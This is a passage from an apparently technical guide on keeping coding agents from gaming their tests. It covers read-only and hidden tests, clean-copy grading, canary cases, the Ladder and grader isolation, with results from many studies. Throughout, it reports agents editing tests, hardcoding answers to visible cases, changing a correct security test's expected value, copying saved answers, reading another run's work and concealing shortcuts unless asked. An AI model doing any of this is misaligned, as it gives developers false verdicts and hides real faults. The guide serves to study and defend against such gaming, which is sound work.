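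When the test files are read-only, the operating system enforces the restriction on every program that runs under the agent's account. A stricter option is a read-only mount, in which the developer attaches the test folder to the agent's isolated environment so that nothing inside the environment can write to the folder.

Everything else that the verdict depends on remains open to tampering. Houlamy and colleagues define tampering with acceptance checks to include changes to the scoring code and to the tools and files that the tests rely on. In *Door's Locked, Try the Window*, Agrawal, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often completed tasks that read-only files should have blocked.

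ImpossibleBench offers a direct comparison of editable, read-only and hidden tests on the bug repairs:

- With editable tests, the agents cheated at the high rates given above.
- With read-only tests, they could no longer gain anything by editing the test files. This helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still pass through tricks in their own code. Their performance on the original, solvable tasks was better than with hidden tests.
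- With hidden tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

In the read-only setting, the researchers also restored the original tests before scoring. Their result therefore reflects both measures, and a developer who only makes the test files read-only may see less benefit.

### Fingerprints and human review

A hash check, like the one in the mobile-network experiments, only detects edits. When a protected file no longer matches its stored hash, the checking script can halt the run, restore the file or record a failure. The script and the stored hashes must be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could update them along with the tests.

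The check catches a change to a listed file however the agent made it, but it can't tell a harmful edit from a sensible one, and it misses changes to unlisted files. Comparing only the final files would also miss temporary edits. In three of Ghosh's runs, the agent changed a test, ran it and then restored the original.

A human reviewer can judge whether a change to a test is legitimate. Code-hosting services can require a named person to approve any change to the test folder before it enters the main version of a project. This protects everyone who later relies on the tests, but before the review the agent can still report results from the edited tests in its working copy.

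Reviewers can also miss a bad edit because it may look exactly like a good one. Liang and colleagues tested agents that had spent several sessions updating outdated tests to match correct code and had kept notes on how to do it. They gave these agents 50 cases of the opposite situation, in which a correct test was failing because a safeguard in the code was broken, and the code was locked. The right response was to leave the test alone and report the problem.

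When agents with these notes disabled a correct test, 79% of the time they did so by changing only its expected value to match the faulty output. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. The agents disabled the test for it in 33 of 60 runs, and 30 of the altered tests required that an unknown user be able to delete things. After ten practice sessions, no Claude run that hid a fault did so by deleting a test or an assertion, so a script that counts tests would not have detected this.

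In such a case, the reviewer sees one changed value in a passing test. The reviewer needs to ask which requirement changed and reject the edit if none did. That takes more care than people usually give to small changes. Because each one looked like progress, Meiklejohn reviewed and approved a series of fixes to the permit system that could not have worked.

### Grading with a clean copy

In the strongest of the six measures, the harness replaces the agent's versions of the test files with the originals before grading, so the agent's edits to them don't affect the verdict. SWE-bench Verified does this, which is why the test edits that CAISI found there didn't help the models.

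*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the effect on machine-learning tasks, where agents had to improve a score computed by a script in their own folder. Without being told to, the agents tried to change the script in half of all runs. These attempts succeeded when the harness used the agent's version of the script, but none succeeded when the harness recorded changes with a hash and computed the score from a clean external copy.

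The protection increased the median running time by roughly 25–31%, but by only about 2% in control runs where the agent changed nothing. The models were TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, which are tiny and old by current standards. The rate of attempts was 50% for both models, and the study used two agent designs, so one design may account for all the attempts. The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence about current agents. The result for the clean copy should apply better to them, since it doesn't depend on how often an agent tries.

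Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks, which showed that neither protection is enough alone. The attack always got at the held-out test data when the scoring script was clean but reading was unrestricted, and it always changed the score when the data was protected but the script could be edited. Using the two protections together stopped both attacks.

A clean copy of the tests can't restore checks inside the program under repair, like the assertion that o4-mini disabled. The clean tests also have to run the agent's code, which could affect the verdict, and Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench to limit that effect. Restoring the original tests also discards any good tests that the agent wrote, unless someone reads them and adds them to the originals.

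### A way to stop and report

Sometimes a locked test is wrong, so the agent can't pass it honestly and isn't allowed to correct it. If its only instruction is to make the tests pass, it can comply only by cheating. The agent needs an explicit instruction to stop and report the problem, and the harness needs a way to receive the report.

Agrawal, Scheurer and colleagues tested instructions meant to keep agents from editing read-only files. Telling agents not to edit these files was unreliable. When the bug was in a read-only file, both Claude models still completed the task every time. Asking agents to stop and report the issue in that situation eliminated violations in all 240 runs, ten for each of three models on eight tasks. The researchers suggest that models treat stopping as a failure unless the request makes it part of the task.

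Zhong and colleagues added an option to the harness that let agents that found an error in a task end the run by submitting a set phrase asking for human intervention. On the conflicting bug repairs, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. The option reduced cheating much less for Opus 4.1.

Asking the agent for a report at the end also helps. Ghosh asked the agents what they had changed, why, and what the user should know. In all 55 runs that had passed an impossible task, the agent admitted that its code contained a special case. Without the question, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned the special case in none of 52 runs. Ghosh's wording encouraged disclosure, so a vaguer request might produce less of it.

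For the web shop, the developer could use the second file described earlier, where the agent records its progress. In place of "passes", each criterion gets a status with a third option:

```json
{
  "P1": { "status": "passes" },
  "P3": { "status": "not yet" },
  "P4": { "status": "blocked",
          "reason": "P4 expects 1 page for an empty shop,
                     but an older test expects 0" }
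}
```

The instructions could then read: "If a test seems wrong, or the fix requires a file you may not edit, do not look for another way to make the test pass. Mark the criterion as blocked, explain why, and stop." The harness should alert a person when this happens. If the developer compares agents by the number of criteria they pass, a criterion that an agent justifiably marks as blocked should not count as a failure, or the comparison will favour agents that cheat.

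An agent may still cheat when its instructions give it an honest way to give up. In one experiment from *why do models task game*, the instructions told DeepSeek v4 Pro to leave its change as a draft and undo it if it couldn't make a chart load fast enough. In two of 77 runs, the model met the speed target by making the chart inaccurate, recognized that the automatic checks would not catch this, and marked the change as ready.

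### Code written to fit the visible tests

Locking the tests doesn't stop an agent from writing special cases like the paging function's line for 45 and 20. The agents in Ghosh's study could edit the tests, yet all 55 cheating solutions fitted the code to the faulty test. None left an altered test behind, so running a clean copy of the tests would have caught none of them. In 16 of the 55, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The usual remedy is to hide some of the tests, but that has weaknesses too.

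*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares three ways of detecting this and other kinds of reward hacking. Its benchmark has 154 hard contest problems. The agent has ten minutes and can read and edit all four files in its folder: the problem statement, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs them. Most of the problems are solvable, but in nine the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. The paper analyses these "ambiguous" problems separately.

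The first detector is a set of held-out tests. The researchers removed 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A solution that passes the visible cases but fails a held-out one is suspect. The second detector is a model judge that reads the problem statement and the final solution. The third flags any attempt to edit or delete the test files. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

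The main comparison used three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 unambiguous problems, clear reward hacking was rare, at 0.7% for Codex, 2.1% for Claude Code and 0.7% for Gemini CLI. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hardcoded answers to particular test cases four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

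The GPT-5 judge did best. On the unambiguous problems, it missed no known case and raised one false alarm, but the sample contained only 12 true cases, and contest problems are short. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on ImpossibleBench, model judges caught 86–89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the bug repairs. In some missed cases, the agent had given a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

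Held-out tests added little to the judge, and they flagged some honest attempts while missing some shortcuts. Of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were reward hacks, three were shortcuts that worked for only some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones. Gabor and colleagues think poor coverage in the original test suites may explain part of this.

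Edit detection caught no bad solutions. Every flag came from Gemini, which usually deleted the test script after its solution had passed, probably because it was trained to clean up temporary files. In one case it altered the script, but its solution was still correct. The detector still has a use, because the judge wasn't given the test files and couldn't have detected an edit to them, and on ImpossibleBench the Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests. The difference in results may come from the tasks, since agents seem more willing to correct a test that is plainly wrong than to loosen one that is too strict.

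Gabor and colleagues later ran ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in the same harness. They found no clear trend in hacking over time, except that Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less than its older ones. They could not rule out that hacking had shifted to harder problems than the ones they tested.

### What locked tests cost

If the agent can't change the tests, someone else has to update them when the requirements change. Suppose the shop's owner decides that an empty shop should have no pages. The agent can write the new code quickly, but then has to wait for a person to update P4. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the violations on ImpossibleBench were corrections to wrong tests, which broke the instructions but were arguably what a user would want.

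A locked system needs an emergency route around its checks, and a person should control that route. During a live concert, a faulty change left every page of Meiklejohn's app blank. It had passed all the checks because none of them tested whether the finished page appeared. Reversing it the normal way would have meant running the same checks again, and there wasn't time, so Meiklejohn bypassed them and rolled back three releases directly on the hosting service.

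Letting agents maintain the tests can also make them more likely to cheat later. After ten sessions of legitimate test repairs, the agents that Liang and colleagues studied had often written themselves a note such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". With its own notes, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the conflicting bug repairs, up from 29%. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and four for Sonnet 4.6, while Fable 5's rate barely changed. A team that wants an agent to update outdated tests can give the job to a separate session and keep that session's notes away from the agents that write the code.

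## Keeping some tests hidden from the agent

Locking the tests doesn't stop an agent from writing special cases for them, so developers often split the tests into a visible set and a hidden set. If a visible test has 45 products with 20 to a page, a special case for those numbers won't help the agent pass a hidden test with 61 products. The agent's best option is to write a function that works for any numbers.

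Machine-learning researchers have long trained models on one part of a dataset and measured them on a "holdout" that the models never saw. But in software, a test states a requirement as well as measuring the work, so a developer who hides a test may also hide a requirement. Another problem, for both software and data, is that each score on the hidden cases reveals a little about them.

### Hidden tests must not add requirements

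Every hidden test should follow from something the agent has read. In the web shop's spec file, P2 forbids an empty page after a full last page, and P5 requires that customers see all products except withdrawn ones. A fair hidden test combines them by checking that a shop with 20 products to a page needs only one page for 21 products when one is withdrawn. A function that counts withdrawn products returns two, and customers get a blank second page. That function can pass all five visible checks, because 44 and 45 products both need three pages.

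A hidden test would be unfair if it required an error message when the owner sets the page size to zero, because the spec file doesn't mention this. An agent could fail the test without breaking any requirement, and could pass only by guessing correctly.

In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) lets the test-writing agent write a test only if it can cite the clause of the specification that requires the behaviour being tested.

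This rule is easy to break by accident. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes a benchmark built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Models wrote the specifications from the developers' tests, which the coding agents never see. Three models from different companies then checked whether each specification covered everything the tests demanded. At first, only 74.6% of the 6,688 specifications were accepted by all three. The researchers had models rewrite most of the rest and discarded 62 that the reviewers still disputed. The models that wrote these specifications could see the tests, so a team that writes its specifications and tests separately may well do worse.

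### The gap between visible and hidden scores

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests to measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. Each of its 30 tasks requires the agent to build a complete program from a specification. The programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, a visible suite checks one feature at a time and a hidden suite checks the same features in combination. In the database task, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test combines all three in one query. A reference solution passes both suites, which proves that the tests are consistent with each other.

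The researchers define the gap as

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the work passes and s_test is the share of hidden tests. One agent passed every visible test on the database task and 35% of the hidden ones, so its Δ was 65 percentage points.

Visible scores were close to perfect for every model, while hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two grew with the size of the program, measured in lines of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by an estimated 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although the abstract says 28. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so program size leaves most of the variation unexplained.

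One likely reason for the trend is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so a suite that tests each feature once covers a shrinking share of what can go wrong.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, which is only a rough guide to programming ability. The study used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are several releases old, so today's gaps may be smaller.

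Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but it can reflect either deliberate exploits or poor engineering. On the C compiler task, one agent submitted a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together, as in the database example. The researchers don't consider this deliberate. A small gap doesn't prove that the work is good, because a program that fails every test has a Δ of zero. A developer should therefore look at s_test first and use Δ to judge how misleading the visible score was.

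The compiler run also shows why a harness shouldn't choose between candidates by visible score alone. Earlier in the run, the agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run chose the table of answers over it because the table's visible score was higher.

Adding more visible tests does not reliably replace hidden ones. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

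Hidden tests also miss whatever the people who wrote them didn't think of. Claude Opus 4.6, working under human supervision, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed an established suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected, which nobody had noticed because the established suite contained only valid programs.

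### An agent that can run a test doesn't need to read it

A developer might keep the test code secret but let the agent run the tests and see which ones pass. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, tried this with two versions of GitHub's Copilot coding agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The task was to rebuild an interactive data table, written for one web framework, as a reusable library for another. The researchers had 222 tests of its behaviour and gave the agents three levels of exposure:

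- no access to the tests;
- permission to run them, with a warning to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal";
- permission to run them, without the warning and with less guidance on how to work.

Agents with permission saw the name of each test and whether it passed, but never its code. Each agent did the task three times at each level, for 18 runs in total.

Testing a component library requires something to display the table in a browser, so the tests run against a small demo application that is supposed to use the library. After each run, the researchers checked four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They looked for any that worked in the demo but were missing from the library, or that the demo had reimplemented instead of using the library's version.

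| Access to the tests | Agent | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs where the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Run, with warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Run, with warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Run, no warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Run, no warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

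The agent that scored 161 was allowed to run the tests but never did, and it built a real library. Of the 11 runs that used the tests, seven put at least one feature in the demo instead of the library. One delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, although the task called for reusable parts.

To confirm that the demos were bypassing the libraries, Ma and colleagues replaced library functions with empty ones and ran the tests again. In one GPT run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

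These tests were visible by the definition used here, since the agents could run them while working. The test names and pass/fail results were enough to guide the agents' work, and one agent ran the suite 114 times. But hiding the tests would not have fixed everything. None of them checked whether the demo used the library, so the suite would still have given full marks to work that did not meet the main requirement. Before hiding a suite, a developer should ask whether something other than the requested product could pass it.

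The study covers one task and two agents, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. The warning may have helped Claude, but three runs per condition are too few to tell.

### Storing the tests out of reach

StrongDM, whose AI team builds software for managing user permissions, depends on its tests more than most companies do because its rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, says the team's early agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true", which can pass a narrow test. The team now writes "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. A model judges the results, and the team tracks "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of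 services such as Slack and Jira to run thousands of scenarios an hour.

In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the scenarios to testing by an outside quality-assurance team, which is effective but expensive when people do it. The comparison is reasonable, but McCarthy reports no measurements of how well the method works. The word "often" also implies that some scenarios stay in the codebase, where an agent may be able to read them.

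The evidence is better on what happens when agents can access the answers. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems in which one model rewrites another agent's instructions to raise its score, mostly on reviews of legal documents. In early runs, the agents had tools for reading files, and their folders still held results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. These agents scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, but the score fell to 68.1% after Wahi deleted the old results and removed the file tools. On five smaller suites, scores fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

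Losing the tools may have caused some of that drop, since an honest agent could also have used them, and each figure comes from a single run. But six perfect scores are hard to explain without copying, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected answer exactly.

Wahi responded with a system called PROCTOR. It removes the file tools and also controls what the agents learn from the hidden cases:

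1. It runs the whole suite once, then puts about a fifth of the cases in a hidden set with the same proportion of passes and failures as the rest.
2. It freezes this split for the whole run. If it drew a new split each round, almost every case would sooner or later be visible.
3. The agents that diagnose failures and propose changes see only visible cases.
4. After each round, the coordinating agent reads one number from the hidden set, the overall pass rate. It never looks at which cases failed.

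The last rule greatly reduces what each evaluation reveals. With 19 hidden cases, a list of passes and failures carries up to 19 bits of information. An overall score has only 20 possible values, so it carries at most about 4.3 bits.

Feedback can also reveal the answers to the agent. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, agents wrote programs to identify Quran verses in transcripts of recitations. Whenever a program made a mistake, the failure report printed the correct verse. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers per run, while Claude Code's contained none. In a second study, the researchers hid 107 of the 258 recordings, removed the answers from the reports, told both agents about the split and gave each run its own clean copy of the project. Codex's programs then contained no hardcoded verses. The researchers made all four changes together, so it is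 unclear which mattered most.

The runs were isolated because one agent had used the project's shared Git history to read another run's unfinished solution. In the second study, Codex's programs identified and divided the verses in the hidden recordings more accurately than Claude's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, even though Codex had memorized answers when it could.

An agent that can modify its own harness needs closer monitoring, because the harness controls what the agent sees. In *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), one model rewrote the harness while another trained in it. The system checks whether each new version gives access to the hidden tests. In a separate trial, this check rejected six proposals that would have given such access.

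### Canary cases

An authoring mistake exposed the leak in Wahi's contract suite. The expected answer to one case wrongly said that the full stop in a standard opening paragraph was a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, but the agents with access to the saved results gave it.

Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them canaries, after the decoy passwords that security teams leave for intruders to find. If one of 47 cases is a canary, an honest agent can pass at most 46, or 97.9%, so a perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. A canary can expose copying by a route nobody anticipated, because it depends on the agent's answer and not on how the agent got it.

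One canary may miss an agent that copies only some of the answers. If the agent copies a random 30% of them, one canary has a 30% chance of catching it, and five have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). An agent that recognizes the canaries can avoid them, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen.

Canaries are deliberate exceptions to the rule against unstated requirements, so they shouldn't count toward the score. A system should also leave them out of the failures it shows to the agent making improvements. Otherwise that agent may spend time trying to satisfy an absurd requirement, and could set off a false alarm if it succeeds.

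### Repeated scoring uses up the hidden set

Even if no file leaks, a developer who scores many candidates on the same hidden cases will overestimate the best one. Suppose an agent produces 20 independent candidates, each with a true pass rate of 70%, and the developer scores them all on 19 hidden cases. Candidates pass 13.3 cases on average, but some score higher by chance, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

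If p is the true pass rate and n is the number of cases, the expected score of the best candidate is roughly

p + 1.87 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the typical amount of luck in one score, and the luckiest of 20 candidates can expect 1.87 times that amount. For 19 cases, this gives 0.70 + 1.87 × 0.105, or about 90%. The exact figure is 88%, as the approximation is a little off for so few cases. With 1,000 cases, the typical luck is only 1.4 points and the expected best score is about 73%.

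All 20 candidates in this example are equally good, so the developer hasn't chosen a bad one, but the reported score is 18 points too high. When candidates differ in quality, a small test set also makes the choice less reliable. If one of the 20 has a true pass rate of 80%, it will score higher than all the others only about 15% of the time on 19 cases, but almost always on 1,000.

A realistic hidden set might have 19 cases, the size of the largest one in Wahi's work, which was taken from a suite of 100. One optimization run raised the visible score by 11.1 points and the hidden score by 10.5, which Wahi considers good evidence of real improvement. The hidden gain amounts to two cases out of 19. Repeating an unchanged evaluation usually moved the result by no more than one case, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Wahi's other hidden sets had only four to eight cases,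 and Wahi treats their results as a warning of possible problems rather than a measurement.

Scoring the chosen candidate again on cases that weren't used to choose it corrects for luck in the selection. Its expected score on those cases is 70%, however many candidates it was compared with.

The problem gets worse if the agent learns the hidden score and keeps working, because it can then keep only the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, the work fits the hidden test cases even though the agent has never seen them. Zhao and colleagues observed the same effect with visible tests in an earlier study of code for graphics processors. The agents were trying to speed up individual routines, and the researchers checked whether complete programs also got faster. Between the 10th and the 100th step, the gap between success on the individual routines and success on complete programs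 grew from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points. The same could happen with a hidden score if the agent uses it to guide every step.

### The Ladder

Organizers of machine-learning competitions face this problem on a large scale, because contestants may submit thousands of entries and see a score for each. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes keeping the public score accurate by announcing a new best score only when an entry beats the old one by a clear margin, and by rounding the announced score.

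Let Sₜ be the hidden score of submission t, Bₜ the score the organizer announces after it, and η the margin. Blum and Hardt state the rule for errors, where lower is better. For scores, where higher is better, B₀ starts at 0 and the rule is:

- if Sₜ > Bₜ₋₁ + η, set Bₜ to Sₜ, rounded to the nearest multiple of η;
- otherwise, leave Bₜ equal to Bₜ₋₁.

Suppose the margin is 0.05 and four submissions score 0.71, 0.73, 0.70 and 0.78. The organizer announces 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80. The contestant doesn't learn that the second attempt scored slightly higher than the first, so they can't build on a difference that may be luck.

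Each new announcement is at least η higher than the last, so with a margin of 0.05 the score can change no more than 20 times. All other submissions get the same reply, that they did not improve enough. This limits how much a contestant can learn about the hidden cases, and Blum and Hardt turn the limit into an error bound. With n hidden cases, k submissions and a suitable η, the announced score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. With high probability, the difference is never more than a constant times

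(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

If the organizer instead publishes every exact score, a determined contestant can raise the error to the order of √(k/n), which grows quickly with the number of submissions, k.

Leaving out the constant, the Ladder's bound for 1,000 hidden cases is about 0.21 after 20 submissions and 0.25 after 10,000. The method's great strength is that the bound hardly depends on the number of submissions, but it does depend heavily on the number of cases. With 19 cases and 20 submissions it is 0.68, which is too large to be useful for scores between 0 and 1. These are worst-case figures, and typical errors should be smaller, but they suggest that the Ladder can't make a tiny hidden set reliable. It also doesn't remove ordinary luck, so in the example of the 20 candidates it would still report a score near 88%.

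Blum and Hardt also describe a version that does not require choosing a margin. It announces a new score only when the improvement is larger than the typical chance variation between the two submissions.

The guarantee allows contestants to choose each submission in any way they like, including in response to earlier scores. It does assume three things about the organizer's side:

- The hidden cases are independent random draws from the situations that matter.
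- Each case contributes a score within a fixed range, such as 0 for a failure and 1 for a pass.
- The announced score is the contestant's only source of information about the hidden cases.

Software projects often violate the first assumption, because people choose tests one by one instead of sampling them. If a compiler's hidden tests contain only valid programs, the Ladder can give an accurate score for valid programs but no information about invalid ones. A folder of saved answers violates the third assumption. The Ladder also can't help if the expected answers are wrong, which also happened in Wahi's project.

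A harness can apply the same rule to an agent. After each attempt, the harness returns either a new rounded best score or "no clear improvement".

### What the agent loses

Hiding tests also takes away information that an honest agent could use. On ImpossibleBench, hiding them nearly eliminated cheating, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Cuadron and Gupta measured a milder form of this drawback. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, and each request builds on the code left by the one before. In one experiment, they compared projects that included the tests for earlier, accepted requests with projects that didn't. The tests that defined the new request stayed hidden in both.

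Agents completed the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often when they could see the earlier tests. This figure covers GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the only two models with clean runs under both conditions. The visible tests helped agents notice when a change broke something that used to work, and learn names and conventions that later requests relied on but did not state.

A developer can recover some of this by writing the names and conventions into the specification, where they belong anyway. It may also be reasonable to reveal a feature's tests once the grader has accepted the feature, while keeping the tests for current work hidden. The revealed tests protect against accidental damage, but they are weaker evidence about later work because an agent can write code to fit them.

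Withholding the verdict on the current request hurts performance more. When ten agents worked through the chains with no feedback, they completed an average of 51%. Telling them only that verification had failed, then giving them one chance to repair the work, raised this to 59%. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test.

Agents fix mistakes faster when feedback is more specific. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed about 30% of the mistakes after one message that said only "failed", and between 54% and 59% after eight such messages. Naming the failing tests once led to about as many fixes as three rounds of "failed" messages.

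The developer therefore has to decide how much secrecy to give up for better work. The developer can get some of both by dividing the tests into three sets. The agent can read and run the first set. It receives limited feedback on the second, such as a bare verdict or a score released under the Ladder's rule. The grader uses the third set once, after the work is finished, and the developer reports only that score. Machine-learning researchers divide their data the same way, into training, validation and test sets. The main drawback is that someone has to write enough tests for all three sets.

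### Turning failed hidden tests into visible ones

In Rehan's method, TDAD, one agent writes tests from a specification, and another revises the instructions of a third, such as a customer-service agent, until the third passes the visible tests. Between 30% and 60% of the tests are hidden, in storage that the revising agent's environment cannot open. Many of them vary a visible test by rewording a customer's request or setting an amount exactly at a refund limit. A hidden test will eventually find a real fault that the developer wants the revising agent to fix, and TDAD includes a procedure for this.

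Rehan tried the method on four specifications, three times each. In 11 of the 12 runs, the finished agent passed every visible test, and these 11 agents passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. After changes to the specifications, only seven of 12 runs succeeded, with an average of 78% on the hidden tests. The hidden tests stayed hidden throughout these experiments. For real products, Rehan recommends making any failed hidden tests visible and revising the agent again, but did not test how well this works.

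Showing the agent a fault it needs to fix is sensible, but it distorts the hidden score. Suppose a product passes 36 of 40 hidden tests, or 90%, and the developer makes the four failed tests visible. The product passes all 36 tests that are still hidden, so its hidden score is now 100%, although the code has not changed. The agent can then make the four visible tests pass with special cases, and the hidden score will stay at 100%.

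To keep the score meaningful, the developer should replace each revealed test with a new hidden test of the same requirement. In the web shop, suppose the test with 21 products, one of them withdrawn, fails and becomes visible. Its replacement could have 43 products with three withdrawn, which should make two pages. A function that counts withdrawn products would return three, even if it had a special case for 21.

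The developer should make these replacements between rounds and also score the old version of the product on the new set, to separate the effect of changes in the product from the effect of changes in the tests. Models can write many of the replacements, since a complete TDAD run, including writing the tests, usually cost $2 to $3. But people still need to write some of them, because Rehan found that the model avoided writing truly hostile or profane messages, even for tests of whether an agent could handle abuse.

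## Separating the grader from the agent's code

Locked and hidden tests can still give a false verdict, because the grader usually has to run the agent's code. Most test programs load the code and call it directly, which makes the code and the test parts of one running program. Even after the agent has stopped working, its code therefore has the same access to files, tools and results as the test.

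In the web shop, for example, the paging function could contain code that changes how the test program records results. The developer would then see a pass whatever number the function returned.

In the earlier notation, the developer wants to know S(w, c₀), the score of the work w under the frozen criterion c₀, but receives only a report, R. When the agent's code runs alongside the grader,

R = R(S(w, c₀), w).

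The agent's work can affect the grader's report both through the score it earns and directly. Locking and hiding the tests protects the success criteria, c₀, but doesn't stop the work from changing the report directly.

### How running code can cause a false verdict

Apart from forging a pass, the code may benefit from a test tool that the agent altered while it was working, or from a grader that counts a crashed test as a pass. Houlamy and colleagues also came across examples of two other classes in their list of attacks:

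- Leftovers from one test can affect the next. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has a task that asks for a file that works as both a Python and a C program. Its original tests let the Python half tamper with the C half.
- Output can harm the software that reads it. One of the researchers' own graders reserved memory according to a number that the agent's code supplied, so a huge number could have used up all the memory on the machine.

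Training can reinforce this behaviour. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on programming problems after describing some ways to bypass the test program. The models' pass rate rose under that program but stayed near zero under a stricter grader that compared the values the code returned.

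### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how exposed existing benchmarks are to exploitation. Its tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent study a benchmark's grading, look for flaws, and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving any task. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions that a model being evaluated would have.

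BenchJack's exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The audit found 219 flaws in eight classes. These results show what a determined attacker could do, but they don't measure how often agents exploit such flaws in practice.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Errors in scoring logic were common, but an attacker usually had to exploit them one task at a time. The rarer flaws that came from the agent and the grader sharing an environment tended to work on every task at once.

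These shared-environment flaws were also hard to repair. A coding agent patched each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found, and this stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked again, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". After three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of tasks on the four benchmarks with better designs, and none on two of them.

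The first item on the researchers' 30-point checklist for benchmark designers is to run the grading code outside the agent's environment.

### Three arrangements for grading

A developer has to decide both where the agent's code runs during grading and where the verdict is reached. Most benchmarks use containers for this. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and running programs, and a developer can start a clean one from a saved image in seconds. The three main arrangements are:

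| Arrangement | Where the agent's code runs | Where the grader reaches the verdict | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading in the agent's own environment | Where the agent worked | In the same place | Terminal-Bench 2.0, sudo L7 |
| Grading in a fresh environment | In a clean container that receives the agent's work | In the same clean container | DeepSWE v1.1, SWE-bench |
| Judging outside | In a clean container that receives the agent's work | In a separate program that the agent's code can't reach | SplitBench |

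Grading in the agent's environment is the simplest arrangement, and it lets the grader check things that are hard to copy, such as a running web server. But everything the agent changed is still there when the tests run.

Datacurve, which publishes the DeepSWE benchmark of long programming tasks, says its harness extracts the agent's saved changes as a patch, then applies and grades the patch in a fresh container. Tools the agent altered and anything it left running therefore don't carry over into grading. However, any file the patch adds is present when the tests run, and the tests still run alongside the code they check.

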